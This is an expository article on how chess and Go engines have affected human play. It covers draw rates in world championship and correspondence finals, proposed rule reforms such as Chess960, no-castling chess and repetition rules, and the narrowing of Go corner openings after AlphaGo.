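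There is direct evidence that the best players now make fewer mistakes. Anbarci and Ismail, in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, had Stockfish 16 check about 25,000 moves from world championship matches between 1910 and 2018. For each move, they subtracted the engine's score for the move played from its score for the best move, then added up these losses. In the tied match of 1951, the losses averaged the equivalent of about 8 pawns per player per game. The average was just under 4 in the tied match of 1987 and 2.3 in 2018.

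The decline was uneven. The figure for the tied 2006 match was 11 pawns, mostly because of one player's total. The measure also counts memorised moves the same as moves found during the game. A player who repeats 20 engine moves from home preparation loses almost nothing on them, so some of the apparent skill is shared preparation.

Game lengths suggest that shared preparation isn't the main cause, because it should produce many draws soon after the opening. Olson found that the average game grew from 37 moves in 1970 to 42 in 2014. Doggers's *What short draws?* reports an analysis by the statistician Jeff Sonas, who found that short draws gradually became more common in the 1990s, then fell steeply from 2006, reaching a record low. Engines were becoming much stronger during that decline, so it is hard to attribute quick draws to them.

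But a long game can still be mostly preparation. The grandmaster John Nunn suggested looking instead for draws that barely leave known theory. Sonas took up the idea and analysed every move in a large database (*Sonas*, ChessBase, 2011). A similar count for the years since 2020 would be the most useful test of how many draws come from similar choices. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's data contain no moves, so they cannot be used for this count.

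Stronger players draw more often, but this doesn't show whether accuracy or preparation is the cause, because they both make fewer mistakes and prepare more. Lichess suggests that opening preparation helps explain why players rated above 2700 draw so often.

### When a draw is enough

Players also draw because it suits them. Suppose a player in a level position can either play for a guaranteed draw or complicate the game, with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of losing. Both plans score half a point on average, but in the last round of a tournament the better choice can depend on the standings. A player who needs a win to finish first has a 30 per cent chance with the risky plan and none with the safe one. If a draw is enough, the safe plan guarantees first place, while the risky plan lowers the chance to 70 per cent.

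In the last classical game of the 2018 world championship match, Carlsen was about a pawn ahead when he offered Caruana a draw. Anbarci and Ismail explain that a tied match favoured Carlsen because he was much stronger at faster time limits. He went on to win the rapid games 3–0. The twelfth draw of the match therefore had more to do with the tiebreak rules than with flawless play or identical preparation.

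The Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, gives players an incentive to play for wins rather than draws, because only the winner earns a title match. Qi found that games in March 2026 between players rated at least 2700 had a substantially lower draw rate than is usual at that level. He attributes this partly to the Candidates and to the games that some participants played in preparation for it. One month is a small sample, but the explanation fits how people played. According to Chess Engine Lab's *A Visual Recap of the 2026 Candidates Tournaments* (2026), Sindarov won five of his first six games, and only about 30 per cent of the games in the open section began with 1.e4, probably because many players wanted to avoid the solid Petroff. Hikaru Nakamura had the highest accuracy, which the recap attributes to his not being interested in complicated positions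 in the second half. Players can therefore make fewer errors by choosing simpler positions, without becoming stronger.

Organisers have tried to pay for wins directly. FIDE's *Wesley So claims his third Sinquefield Cup title* (2026) reports that the tournament set aside $125,000 to share equally among all decisive games. There were 16, so each win earned about $7,800. The players still drew 64 per cent of their 45 games. That is slightly below the 67 per cent that Lichess gives for players rated 2750, but the difference could easily be chance with so few games.

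## Correspondence chess, where players may use engines during the game

Correspondence players can consult an engine throughout the game, whereas over-the-board players must rely on what they remember of its recommendations. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) used to run its games by post and now runs them mainly on a web server. A typical event in Staroske's *Report of the World Tournament Director* (2025) gives each player 50 days for every ten moves, plus 45 days of leave a year. Players face all their opponents at the same time, usually in 16 games in a world championship final.

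Players may consult an engine such as Stockfish about every move, but outside team events, the ICCF's rules for 2025 forbid them to consult another person about a game in progress.

Correspondence chess is about as close as human competition comes to everyone consulting one evaluator at every decision. Players share analysis as well as programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes the tools available to him when he won the 32nd world championship. They included ChessBase's Let's Check, which collects its users' engine analysis, and a Chinese online database that scores opening moves and variations. A player who looks up a position may get an evaluation already produced by someone else's computer.

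### Draws in the world championship finals

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the first 32 finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives those of the 33rd.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
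| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

The count for the first final leaves out six games whose scores are lost. The share of draws rose quickly after the 15th final, to 54 per cent in the 16th and 68 per cent in the 18th, which ended in 2005.

Under the previous section's simple error model, the chance that a player makes a losing error in a game fell from 49 per cent in the first final to 3.4 per cent in the 30th. But the model assumes that players err independently and that opponents punish every losing error. Neither assumption is safe when both players use the same engine. If the engine wrongly judges a lost position to be level, one player may enter it and the other may miss the win. The game is then drawn and the model counts it as error-free, so the 3.4 per cent covers only errors that opponents noticed.

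The lower draw rate in the 32nd final is mostly due to one player, Steffen Bock of Germany, who lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, the draw rate was 97 per cent. Bad moves may not have caused his losses. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of the lost games through Stockfish and found the final positions even.

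Four players tied for first place with nine points and two wins each, and all four had beaten Bock. The crosstable in Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, shows that the other player Edwards beat finished half a point higher than the other players his three rivals beat. This won Edwards the tiebreak and the title. He says that one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

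No game in the 33rd final was decided by play. The former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the tournament, and ten opponents were awarded wins against him. The other 16 players drew all 120 of their games against each other, so those ten all became world champion. The error rate may still be above zero, because at 1.2 per cent per player per game, the model would produce 120 straight draws about one time in twenty.

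The 34th final began in December 2024. By August, 54 per cent of its games had finished, all in draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for 2026.

Weaker correspondence players can run the same programs as the top players but draw far less often. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) examined 149,731 ICCF games between players exactly 50 rating points apart. The odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating and levelled off slightly at the top, where about 95 per cent of games end in draws. Glickman suggests that higher-rated players are more likely to use strong engine analysis. They may also have better hardware, spend more time on each move or know better when to question the engine, and game results don't show how much each of these contributes.

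The openings were more varied than the results. The 136 games of the 32nd final used 17 named openings, most often the Queen's Gambit (26 games), the Ruy Lopez (20) and the Sicilian (18). The effective number of openings, based on the HHI, is 9.4. Edwards writes that most players at this level have removed inferior openings from their repertoires, but many sound ones evidently remain. A similar count for the early finals would show whether variety has fallen.

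### How Edwards found what engines missed

Some of Edwards's earlier wins came from positions that engines misjudged. Against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas he reached a position for which a 2014 opening book gave only castling. Engines of the time also preferred castling, because it leads to an ending in which White is a pawn ahead, but Black can draw that ending by setting up a blockade on the dark squares. Edwards instead offered an exchange of rooks that led to a different, winning ending. The win was too many moves away for the engines to find, and he completed it on move 77.

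In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move on move 12 that engines had rated poorly. Black seems to trap a knight three moves later, but White can then sacrifice the bishop on h7 and win by force. According to Edwards, the computer kept rating the move poorly for days. It confirmed the win only when he started it from the position after the sacrifice, and then only at very high depth. He thinks engines probably neglect lines that look lost early in the search, which fits the way Stockfish skips unpromising branches.

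Edwards knew the sacrifice well because he had written a book about it. Lobanov had often played this opening, but his computer had never detected the danger either. An idea that didn't come from an engine was valuable here because the opponent's engine had missed it too.

Such opportunities became rarer as neural networks improved the engines. Ben-Moshe and Genesove recount that in late 2017 AlphaZero, a neural-network program, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, so the strongest conventional engine was still making mistakes that a better program could exploit. Since then Stockfish has adopted a neural network, and strong hardware has become affordable. When Edwards prepared for the 32nd final, he found nothing promising against the three Petroffs and one Berlin he faced, and neither did anyone else in the field.

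### What a player can still add

Edwards maintains that human players still contribute to the games. He owns two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, yet in some positions more than ten moves get the same score, so the player needs a plan to choose between them. He recommends openings with fixed pawns and plenty of pieces, because forcing lines give the opponent's computer a clear path to equality.

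Edwards's main example from the final is a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov. He planned to force a black pawn to advance to b3 and then break through with his own pawns on the other side of the board, which he believed would win wherever Black put his king. He ran the engine for five days or more on every move of the manoeuvre, but it did not find the plan. He eventually gave the plan up because the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, long enough for a draw under the rules. The game is weaker evidence than his win against Lobanov because nobody has shown that the plan would have won, and the draw matched the engine's level score.

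Others see little left for humans to do. Uski (2023) joked in the forum discussion *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that the first 55 draws were no wonder with 17 versions of Stockfish playing. Another contributor, Uri Blass, would not have been surprised if the only win came from someone miscopying an engine's move. In the ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), Marjan Šemrl describes a player who starts the engine, walks the dog for a few hours and copies the result to the server. Šemrl was promoting a reform at the time, but he has experience of top-level play, having won the 24th championship.

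ICCF results cannot test these views because they do not compare a player using an engine with the same engine playing alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that a person with an engine can outperform an unaided person without outperforming the engine alone. We could conclude that a correspondence player adds something only if the player and engine together scored better than the engine alone, with equal hardware and time.

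Edwards himself provides some evidence that machines account for part of the difference between players. He reports that the Russian team finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Olympiad mainly because sanctions kept its players from obtaining high-performance computers. However, three of the ten joint champions of the 33rd final were Russian, so their hardware was good enough to draw.

The examples are good evidence that skilled players could improve on engines before neural networks became common. Today, whatever players add to the engines' analysis rarely wins games. It may still help them avoid losses, but we can't tell from a long run of draws whether they would have lost without it.

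### What the ICCF has changed since 2023

The draws also undermined the ICCF's ratings. Its old system treated a draw as half a win, so the ratings of top players hardly moved when nearly all their games were drawn. In 2023 the ICCF adopted a system designed by Glickman, in which the chance of a draw depends on the players' strength. For two equally strong players, and ignoring who has White, his formula simplifies to

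odds of a draw = ½ exp(β₀ + β₁θ)

Here θ is a player's strength, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. If β₁ is positive, stronger players draw more often, so a draw is evidence that both players are strong, and both can gain from it. The gain shrinks towards zero as draws become certain, because an expected result is weak evidence of strength. The new formula can therefore do little to separate players who draw every game.

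Another reform tries to separate players by how well they predict each other's moves. Correspondence players can enter conditional moves, which are replies that the server plays automatically if the opponent makes a particular move. Under Šemrl's proposed prediction criterion, players must enter at least one with every move from move 11 to move 40, and they get a point whenever the opponent plays the predicted move. A long sequence can earn several points at once. In a drawn game, the player with more points wins the prediction contest, and Black wins it if they are level. The number of contests won then determines the ranking of players with the same tournament score.

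Organisers have been able to use the prediction contest as the first tiebreak since January 2025. Under the ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* guidelines for the Janko Bohak Memorial, an open tournament, the winner of a decisive game also wins the prediction contest.

Under the rule, a player who always follows the engine's first choice gives points to an opponent who runs the same engine. The ICCF working group hoped that players would look for moves the computer does not suggest. As with surprise moves in tournament chess, the safest alternatives are moves that the engine scores almost as highly as its first choice, so players may vary their moves without relying less on engines. The rule may not reduce draws either. When the group presented the idea in June 2024, every finished game in its test tournament had been a draw.

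The ICCF normally requires players to score more than half the points to qualify for a higher stage, but it waives this rule where organisers use the prediction criterion. Without the waiver, nobody would qualify from a section where every game was drawn. The 34th final started with 15 players instead of 17 because too few qualified players agreed to take part. Interest has held up better at the lower stages, where 221 players entered the preliminaries in 2026, up from 180 the year before.

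A separate experiment scores draws according to the material left on the board. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) announced a 78-game tournament on the ICCF server to test, as a tiebreak, a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win counts 5–0, a draw counts 3–1 in favour of the side with more material, and a draw with equal material counts 2–2. Rutar expects White to avoid lifeless openings because an equal draw becomes a success for Black. A reader objected that players would stop sacrificing pieces because they would lose points if the attack led only to a draw. The objection is serious because a fortress or a strong attack can be worth more than the missing material.

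Other events change the starting position. In a discussion that Uski started, *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), one participant welcomed an event with imposed, unbalanced openings, a method borrowed from engine tournaments. The ICCF's 2026 rules introduce a world championship in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. This makes opening databases less useful, but players can still consult an engine on every move. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) describes an earlier Chess960 event whose final took almost four years and whose organisers added a tiebreak that favours the lower-rated player.

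A ban on engines would be more direct but hard to enforce in games played at home. The CCLA offers its members engine-free events and uses statistics to look for cheating. The ICCF, by contrast, has required all its rated events to allow computers since January 2026.

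## Changing the rules of chess so that preparation counts for less

Organisers of over-the-board chess can keep engines out of the playing hall, but players still arrive with engine analysis they have memorised. Most reforms therefore try to make memorised analysis less useful or draws less attractive. These aims are separate, because a reform can produce more wins while everyone keeps playing the same openings, or make openings more varied without reducing draws.

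### Random starting positions

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The bishops must stand on opposite colours, the king must stand between the rooks, and Black's pieces mirror White's. The bishops have 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs of squares, the queen then has six squares left, and the knights have ten possible pairs. The rooks and king fill the last three squares in the only permitted order. This gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions, including the usual one. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) traces the idea of random starts to a Dutch enthusiast in 1792. The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed the present rules in 1996, and promoters now call the game Freestyle chess.

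In 2025 a private company co-founded by Magnus Carlsen ran a Freestyle tour for elite players, which led to a dispute with FIDE over who may award a world title. FIDE threatened legal action against anyone who used the name "World Championship" without its approval. According to ChessBase's *Freestyle vs. FIDE* (2025), it also told the tour's players to sign a waiver by 4 February if they wanted to stay eligible for its own championship. That day the organisers removed the name from their regulations and FIDE dropped the demand (FIDE, *Freestyle Chess Tour removes “World Championship” claim from its regulations*). Until then, players who wanted a game without opening theory had to consider whether playing it might make them ineligible for the classical title. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to hold a joint championship (FIDE, 2026).

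Eight players contested the 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship in Weissenhaus, Germany, in February. Carlsen beat Fabiano Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final, which used a rapid time limit of 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Behrend (2026), in *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*, reports that Carlsen won the third game from a lost position. The other three games were drawn. McGourty (2026), in *Carlsen Does It Again*, notes that the format had begun a year earlier with classical games over eight days and had since shrunk to three. Even so, the first day's broadcast ran for more than eight hours, partly because players need time to study each new starting position before the game.

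It is unclear how much random starting positions reduce draws. In *World Fischer Random Championship*, forum contributor lkaufman counted five decisive games among the first eight in the semi-finals of an earlier championship, and found that at least one player had missed a win in each of the three draws. But even at the Sinquefield Cup's draw rate of 64 per cent, eight games would contain three or fewer draws about one time in eight. The time limit was also shorter than in classical chess, which makes mistakes more likely. A fair test would have the same players play many games from both random and standard starting positions, with the same time limit.

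Shuffling the starting position doesn't prevent draws that suit both players. At the 2026 Freestyle Open in Karlsruhe, Vincent Keymer and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave played a short draw in the last round and tied for first. Keymer won the tournament on tiebreak, according to FIDE's *Vincent Keymer wins Freestyle Chess Open*.

### Could engines make players converge in Chess960?

Barthelemy ran Stockfish 17.1 on all 960 starting positions. It favoured White in 959 of them, and White's average advantage was a third of a pawn. The usual starting position, at 0.28 pawns, is close to that average. Random starts therefore don't remove White's advantage, and a fair contest still needs each player to have both colours. The extreme scores are less reliable than the average. White's largest advantage was 0.81 pawns at search depth 30, but it fell to about 0.5 when the same position was searched to depth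 40.

Memory is the main obstacle to preparing for Freestyle chess. A professional who plays 40 Freestyle games a year will meet a given starting position about once in 24 years, so deep analysis of any one position is hardly worth learning. General habits are easier to carry over from one starting position to another. *Machine Learning Algorithms to Predict Chess960 Result and Develop Opening Themes* (2023) uses games between top engines to map where the pieces tend to go from each starting position. If players learned such patterns, their play could become more alike even if no two games shared an opening, and a count of opening moves would not show the change.

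Convergence would also depend on how clearly the engine separates the best move from the next one. Barthelemy takes the gap Δ between their scores, in centipawns, and calculates the information needed to choose correctly:

S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10)) bits

The 10 represents the smallest gap that a grandmaster can reliably notice. With no gap, S is 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. With a gap of 30 centipawns, it is 0.07 bits, because the best move is nearly obvious. The total over the first 20 half-moves, which can be at most 20 bits, is 11.2 for the usual starting position and ranges from 2.6 to 17.2 for the others. Two players trained on the same engine would probably follow nearly the same line from the 2.6-bit start, but the engine's scores would leave them plenty of choice from the 17.2-bit start.

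### Imposed openings

Top engines draw so often from the standard starting position that organisers of engine tournaments choose the openings themselves. They pick positions that favour one side and have the engines play each one twice, swapping colours. The best-known example is the Top Chess Engine Championship. VentureBeat reports that AlphaZero also won overall in games that started from positions used in the 2016 championship.

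The right amount of imbalance follows from a short calculation. Let w be the chance that White wins from the imposed position, and assume that all other games are drawn. Two equally strong engines split the pair of games unless White wins exactly one of them, so

chance that the pair has a winner = 2w(1 − w)

| Chance that White wins (w) | Games drawn | Pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 9.5% |
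| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% |

The best positions are on the border between a win and a draw, a score near +1.00 on Stockfish's current scale. If organisers choose positions with much higher scores, nearly every game has a winner but most pairs of games end 1–1, so the low draw rate no longer helps to separate the players.

Varying the first move may not be enough. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), weakened versions of Stockfish played themselves at three strength settings after each of ten forced opening moves. Draw rates did not differ significantly between the moves, but with only about 60 games per move at each setting, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

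Under the three-move ballot used in tournament checkers, players draw a card that fixes the first three moves, then play two games from that position, switching sides for the second. This guarantees variety, but there are fewer than 200 of these openings, so a dedicated player can study them all. Officials leave out openings that are known to lose, whereas engine tournaments look for positions close to lost. The ballot has not prevented draws in top-level play. When the champion Marion Tinsley played the program Chinook in 1992, they drew 33 of their 39 games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues, who had built Chinook, proved by computer that checkers from its normal starting position is a draw with best play.

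Human chess players would give up a lot under either system, because they could no longer choose a repertoire that suits them and would need to play two games to get one fair result. The added variety would also come from whoever selects the openings. If the organisers choose positions by engine score, they still rely on the same evaluator to determine what is playable.

### Making draws worth less

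Norway Chess, an elite tournament, changes the scoring rather than the openings. Anbarci and Ismail explain that it first gave 3 points for a win and sent drawn games to a tie-break, which earned the winner 2 points and the loser 1. It later cut the tie-break winner's score to 1.5 points. The tie-break is an Armageddon game, in which White has more time but a draw counts as a win for Black.

The smaller reward gives players a reason to take risks. In the earlier example, a player chose between a safe draw and a risky plan with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of losing. If both players are equally good at Armageddon, the draw was worth an average of 1.5 points under the first system, exactly half a win, and so was the risky plan. Under the second system, the draw is worth 1.25 points and the risky plan 1.4. The first system gave spectators a winner every day but didn't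 reward risk in the main game.

Armageddon games can be chaotic. In the 2022 US Women's Championship, Irina Krush and Jennifer Yu tied for first, and both blundered badly in the Armageddon game. Short of time, Krush played an illegal move and went on to lose the game and the title. McGourty describes a similar scramble for seventh place in Weissenhaus, where Javokhir Sindarov failed to put his pieces clearly on their squares and resigned when his opponent complained.

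Faster time limits reduce draws by causing more mistakes. In the simple error model used above for tournament draws, raising each player's chance of a losing error from 20 to 30 per cent reduces draws from 64 to 49 per cent. TechSpot reports that Carlsen shifted towards rapid and blitz, where errors are more common and preparation counts for less. But players can use the same memorised openings at any speed, and the time this saves matters more when they have less of it. Faster chess may therefore add little variety, and it lowers the quality of the games.

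### Repetition as a loss for White

In April 2026 Qi proposed that White should lose if White is responsible for a threefold repetition, which now ends the game in a draw. Black could still draw by repetition. In Qi's simulations, punishing both players increased White's advantage because it deprived Black of an important defence. Chinese chess provides a partial precedent, since a player who gives perpetual check loses.

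Qi tested a rule that bars White from making a move that completes a third repetition. When Stockfish played itself from 100 opening systems under this rule, the draw rate fell, and in some set-ups both White and Black won more often. A separate network, trained on more than two million games under the new rule, estimated White's initial advantage at about 0.01 pawns, compared with about 0.22 under the normal rules.

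That last result probably overstates the effect. Stockfish's usual score for the starting position is also about 0.22, but the new network is much less developed than Stockfish, so part of the gap may come from the network and not the rule. Qi also compared two networks on some 10,000 positions in which a network trained under the normal rules would have repeated. White's average score was only 1.2 centipawns lower under the new rule.

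The proposal still needs a precise definition. It penalises White for initiating a repetition, while the simulations penalise White for completing one, and Black may have forced the sequence. The rule could also make White more cautious, since a sacrifice that guarantees at least a draw by perpetual check under current rules could lose the game. Qi acknowledges that the rule needs testing in human games. It would discourage prepared lines that end in a quick repetition, but players could prepare everything else as before.

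### Letting an engine break ties

Anbarci and Ismail propose replacing fast tie-break games with the measure they applied to past title matches, which is Stockfish's estimate of how much advantage, in pawns, each player lost through inferior moves. The player with the smaller total would win the tie-break. In the 2022 US Women's Championship, Krush's total was 159 pawns over 13 games and Yu's was 189, so Krush would have become champion.

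This tie-break rewards agreement with the evaluator that everyone already uses for preparation. Memorised engine moves add almost nothing to a player's total of pawns lost, while an inferior surprise move adds to it even if it works. In the 2018 title match, Carlsen's total was 27.5 pawns and Caruana's was 27.8, so Carlsen would have lost the tie-break if he had twice chosen a sideline that lost 0.2 pawns each time. The correspondence chess federation's prediction contest creates the opposite incentive, because a predictable engine move gives the opponent a point.

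Anbarci and Ismail reply that players already learn all they can from engines, and that a win is still worth more than a tie-break. They add that always choosing the top engine move is a poor way to win, because the opponent may have memorised the answer. Their argument is convincing for a player who needs to win, but a player who is ahead on accuracy and content with a draw would have a new reason to stay close to the engine's choices.

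The engine's errors would also affect the result. At search depth 20, Stockfish gave Anatoly Karpov a total of about minus 200 pawns for one game of the 1987 title match, far better than perfect play would earn. The anomaly disappeared at depth 25. Anbarci and Ismail suggest publishing the engine's settings in advance and treating very close totals as equal. With a 5 per cent threshold, four of the nine tied title matches they studied would have stayed tied.

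### Rule variants tested with AlphaZero

New rules can make old opening theory obsolete, but people would normally need decades to find out how the new game plays. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, shortened that wait by training DeepMind's AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants. The program played 10,000 games against itself in each variant at one second a move, and 1,000 at one minute a move. It chose the first 20 half-moves partly at random, with better moves more likely, so that the games would differ.

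They also estimated how many openings remained plausible, using the probabilities that AlphaZero's network assigned to moves before searching. The counts in the table are Shannon diversities.

| Rule | Plausible sequences of 20 half-moves | Draws compared with normal chess |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | 2.6 trillion | – |
| No castling | 1.0 trillion | Fewer |
| Torpedo (pawns may always advance two squares) | 1.3 trillion | Fewer |
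| Stalemate counts as a win | 4.0 trillion | Slightly fewer |
| Semi-torpedo (pawns may also advance two squares from their third rank) | 55 trillion | Fewer |
| Pawns move only one square | 82,000 trillion | More |

Tomašev and colleagues found that variants with fewer draws tended to have fewer playable openings, probably because these variants demand more precise play. Semi-torpedo is an exception. It has fewer draws than normal chess and about 20 times as many plausible sequences. Draws increased with thinking time under every set of rules, which suggests all these games may be draws with perfect play. A rule change can also have little effect on draws. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same work, reports that counting stalemate as a win reduced them by only 0.8 percentage points at one minute a move.

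No-castling chess went furthest in practice. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the AlphaZero work, promoted it because kings stay exposed for longer. Banning castling also removes the main line of the Berlin Defence, in which White castles on move four. After 1.e4, AlphaZero's network found 40 times as many plausible continuations without castling as with it, although the total across all first moves was lower without castling.

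The first no-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, produced 89 per cent decisive games. In 2021 Viswanathan Anand beat Kramnik 2.5–1.5 in a no-castling match in Dortmund, but three of the four games were drawn. Ahmed (2021), in *Vishy Anand wins No-Castling World Masters against Kramnik*, compares this to the usual draw rate in normal chess. The openings also varied little. Every game began with 1.c4, and Black answered 1...c5 in the first three, as Doggers (2021) records in *Anand Beats Kramnik In No Castling Match*.

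Kramnik expected the extra wins to last only "until the new theory develops". The results of the 2023 Dortmund event, reported in *Caruana Edges Out Kramnik In No Castling Masters Dortmund* (Rodgers, 2023), imply that at most four of the 12 games were drawn. Two games there suggest how new theory could develop. In the fifth round Kramnik surprised Caruana with an opening known as the Hungarian Dragon, but lost. Caruana played it himself in the next round, won, and took the tournament.

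## Go after AlphaGo: new moves and fewer patterns

Go does not need rules that discourage draws. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Stones never move, but a player removes an opposing group by occupying the last empty point next to it. Black has the advantage of starting, so White receives extra points called komi, now usually a number like 6.5. The half point makes a tied score impossible. Shared preparation therefore cannot raise the draw rate as it might in chess, and any convergence has to show up in the moves.

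Games normally begin in the corners, where the two edges make territory easiest to enclose. Over the centuries players worked out joseki, standard corner sequences that leave both sides about equally well off. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a joseki which favours one side eventually drops out of use. Before strong programs existed, players had to judge the balance from experience.

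After AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could not run it at home, but they could study its games, and some borrowed its ideas. When Ke Jie, then the world's best player, faced a newer version in May 2017, he placed his second stone on the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. According to Google's *アルファ碁、次の一手*, hardly any professional played this way, and Ke had taken the idea from AlphaGo.

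By then players also had a strong program of their own. Choi and colleagues date the first public release of such a program to February 2017, when Leela appeared (a Go program, not the chess engine Leela Chess Zero). Later that year DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaGo Zero inspired a series of open-source programs. Michelle Kim reports in MIT Technology Review (*AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, 2026) that South Korean professionals now mostly use KataGo. KataGo marks its top-rated move with a blue spot and estimates both the chance of winning and the final margin.

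### Better decisions and earlier departures

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, about 5.8 million decisions. For each decision, they used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The less the human's move reduced the chance of winning relative to KataGo's, the higher it scored on their index of decision quality. The index stayed almost flat for 66 years and began to climb in 2016–17.

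The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get the game's novelty score, so a game whose tenth move was the first new one scored 50. This score should fall over time, because every new game adds to the stock of known sequences. It did fall for decades, then jumped after AlphaGo as players began to depart from known sequences earlier.

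New moves also became better. Before AI, a game's novel move scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which reduced the gap to 0.09 by 2021.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. They removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99 per cent of games already differ from every earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would have been useless.

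These tests make it unlikely that players only copied whole sequences, but they could miss copying on a smaller scale. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which the player also learned at home. A board position that is new as a whole can also include a corner joseki that both players know by heart.

Another difficulty is that the index uses KataGo, one of the programs players learn from, to judge their play. A player who adopted KataGo's evaluations would score better whether or not those evaluations were right. Most of them probably are, given how far the program exceeds humans, but the index does not separate better play from closer agreement with KataGo.

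Strong players disagree about how much they have gained from AI. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) interprets the same data as evidence that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. But Lee Sedol, quoted in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), said Go had shown that people's ability rises quickly as they learn from AI. He compared the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, to that between heaven and earth.

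### From 200 corner patterns to 20

Choi and colleagues counted joseki (standard corner sequences) in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, recording the first eight alternating moves in each corner. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up between 8 and 13 per cent of those played. Soon after Leela's release, the share of the top four reached 37 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so the effective number of patterns fell from about 200 to about 20.

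One joseki accounts for much of the change. Almost nobody had played it before the programs arrived, and its share then rose sharply to 18.7 per cent. The square of that share is 0.035, or 70 per cent of the new HHI, assuming both figures are from the same year. But this joseki explains only part of the change. If we leave it out and recompute the shares of the other patterns, their effective number is about 44, still far below 200.

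The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns begun by players in the top tenth of the ranking, compared with 52.6 per cent in the bottom tenth. Before 2017 the two groups' patterns were about equally varied. Choi and colleagues suggest that it takes expertise to learn from a program that gives no reasons, because a player who adopts a new joseki must also know how to continue when it ends. Another reason may be that top players have more to lose from a small inaccuracy and so study harder.

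This is stronger evidence of an engine's influence than anything in the chess studies. There is no comparison group of professionals without programs, so the evidence comes from the timing and the moves themselves. The old favourites disappeared within a few years, and the new ones are better balanced by a program's own estimates. Only three quarters of the games contained a corner that met the definition, so if players now break off more corner sequences early to play elsewhere, the count misses any variety in those unfinished corners.

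Go openings narrowed a lot, while the evidence for chess is mixed. In a forum reply to smatovic (2026), in *Article*, Uri Blass guesses that this is because chess has too many moves of equal value, whereas Go programs leave less choice. Nobody seems to have checked. A good test would be to measure the gap between the best and second-best moves in common corner positions, as Barthelemy did for starting positions in Chess960.

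### Four centuries of first moves

Beheim's four centuries of records show a much smaller change over the same years. The diversity of the first two moves peaked in the early 1980s, then declined after about 1985 as more games began with both players taking a 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges that meet at a corner. Diversity was low in 1996 and lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived.

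Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from year to year, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the mix stays the same. The divergence spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its earlier level. Moves three to five show a similar pattern. Nothing after AlphaGo matched the scale of the 1930s, when young professionals introduced whole families of openings that nobody had played before, most of which disappeared after the war.

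The decline in diversity began three decades before superhuman programs existed, so they cannot have caused it. Beheim links it to how players met and exchanged ideas. Using records of who played whom, he found that diversity after the Second World War was highest when professionals formed many small communities. As international tournaments and online servers joined these into a few large ones, a popular idea could spread to everyone and replace the alternatives. Diversity peaked when there were about half as many players as today.

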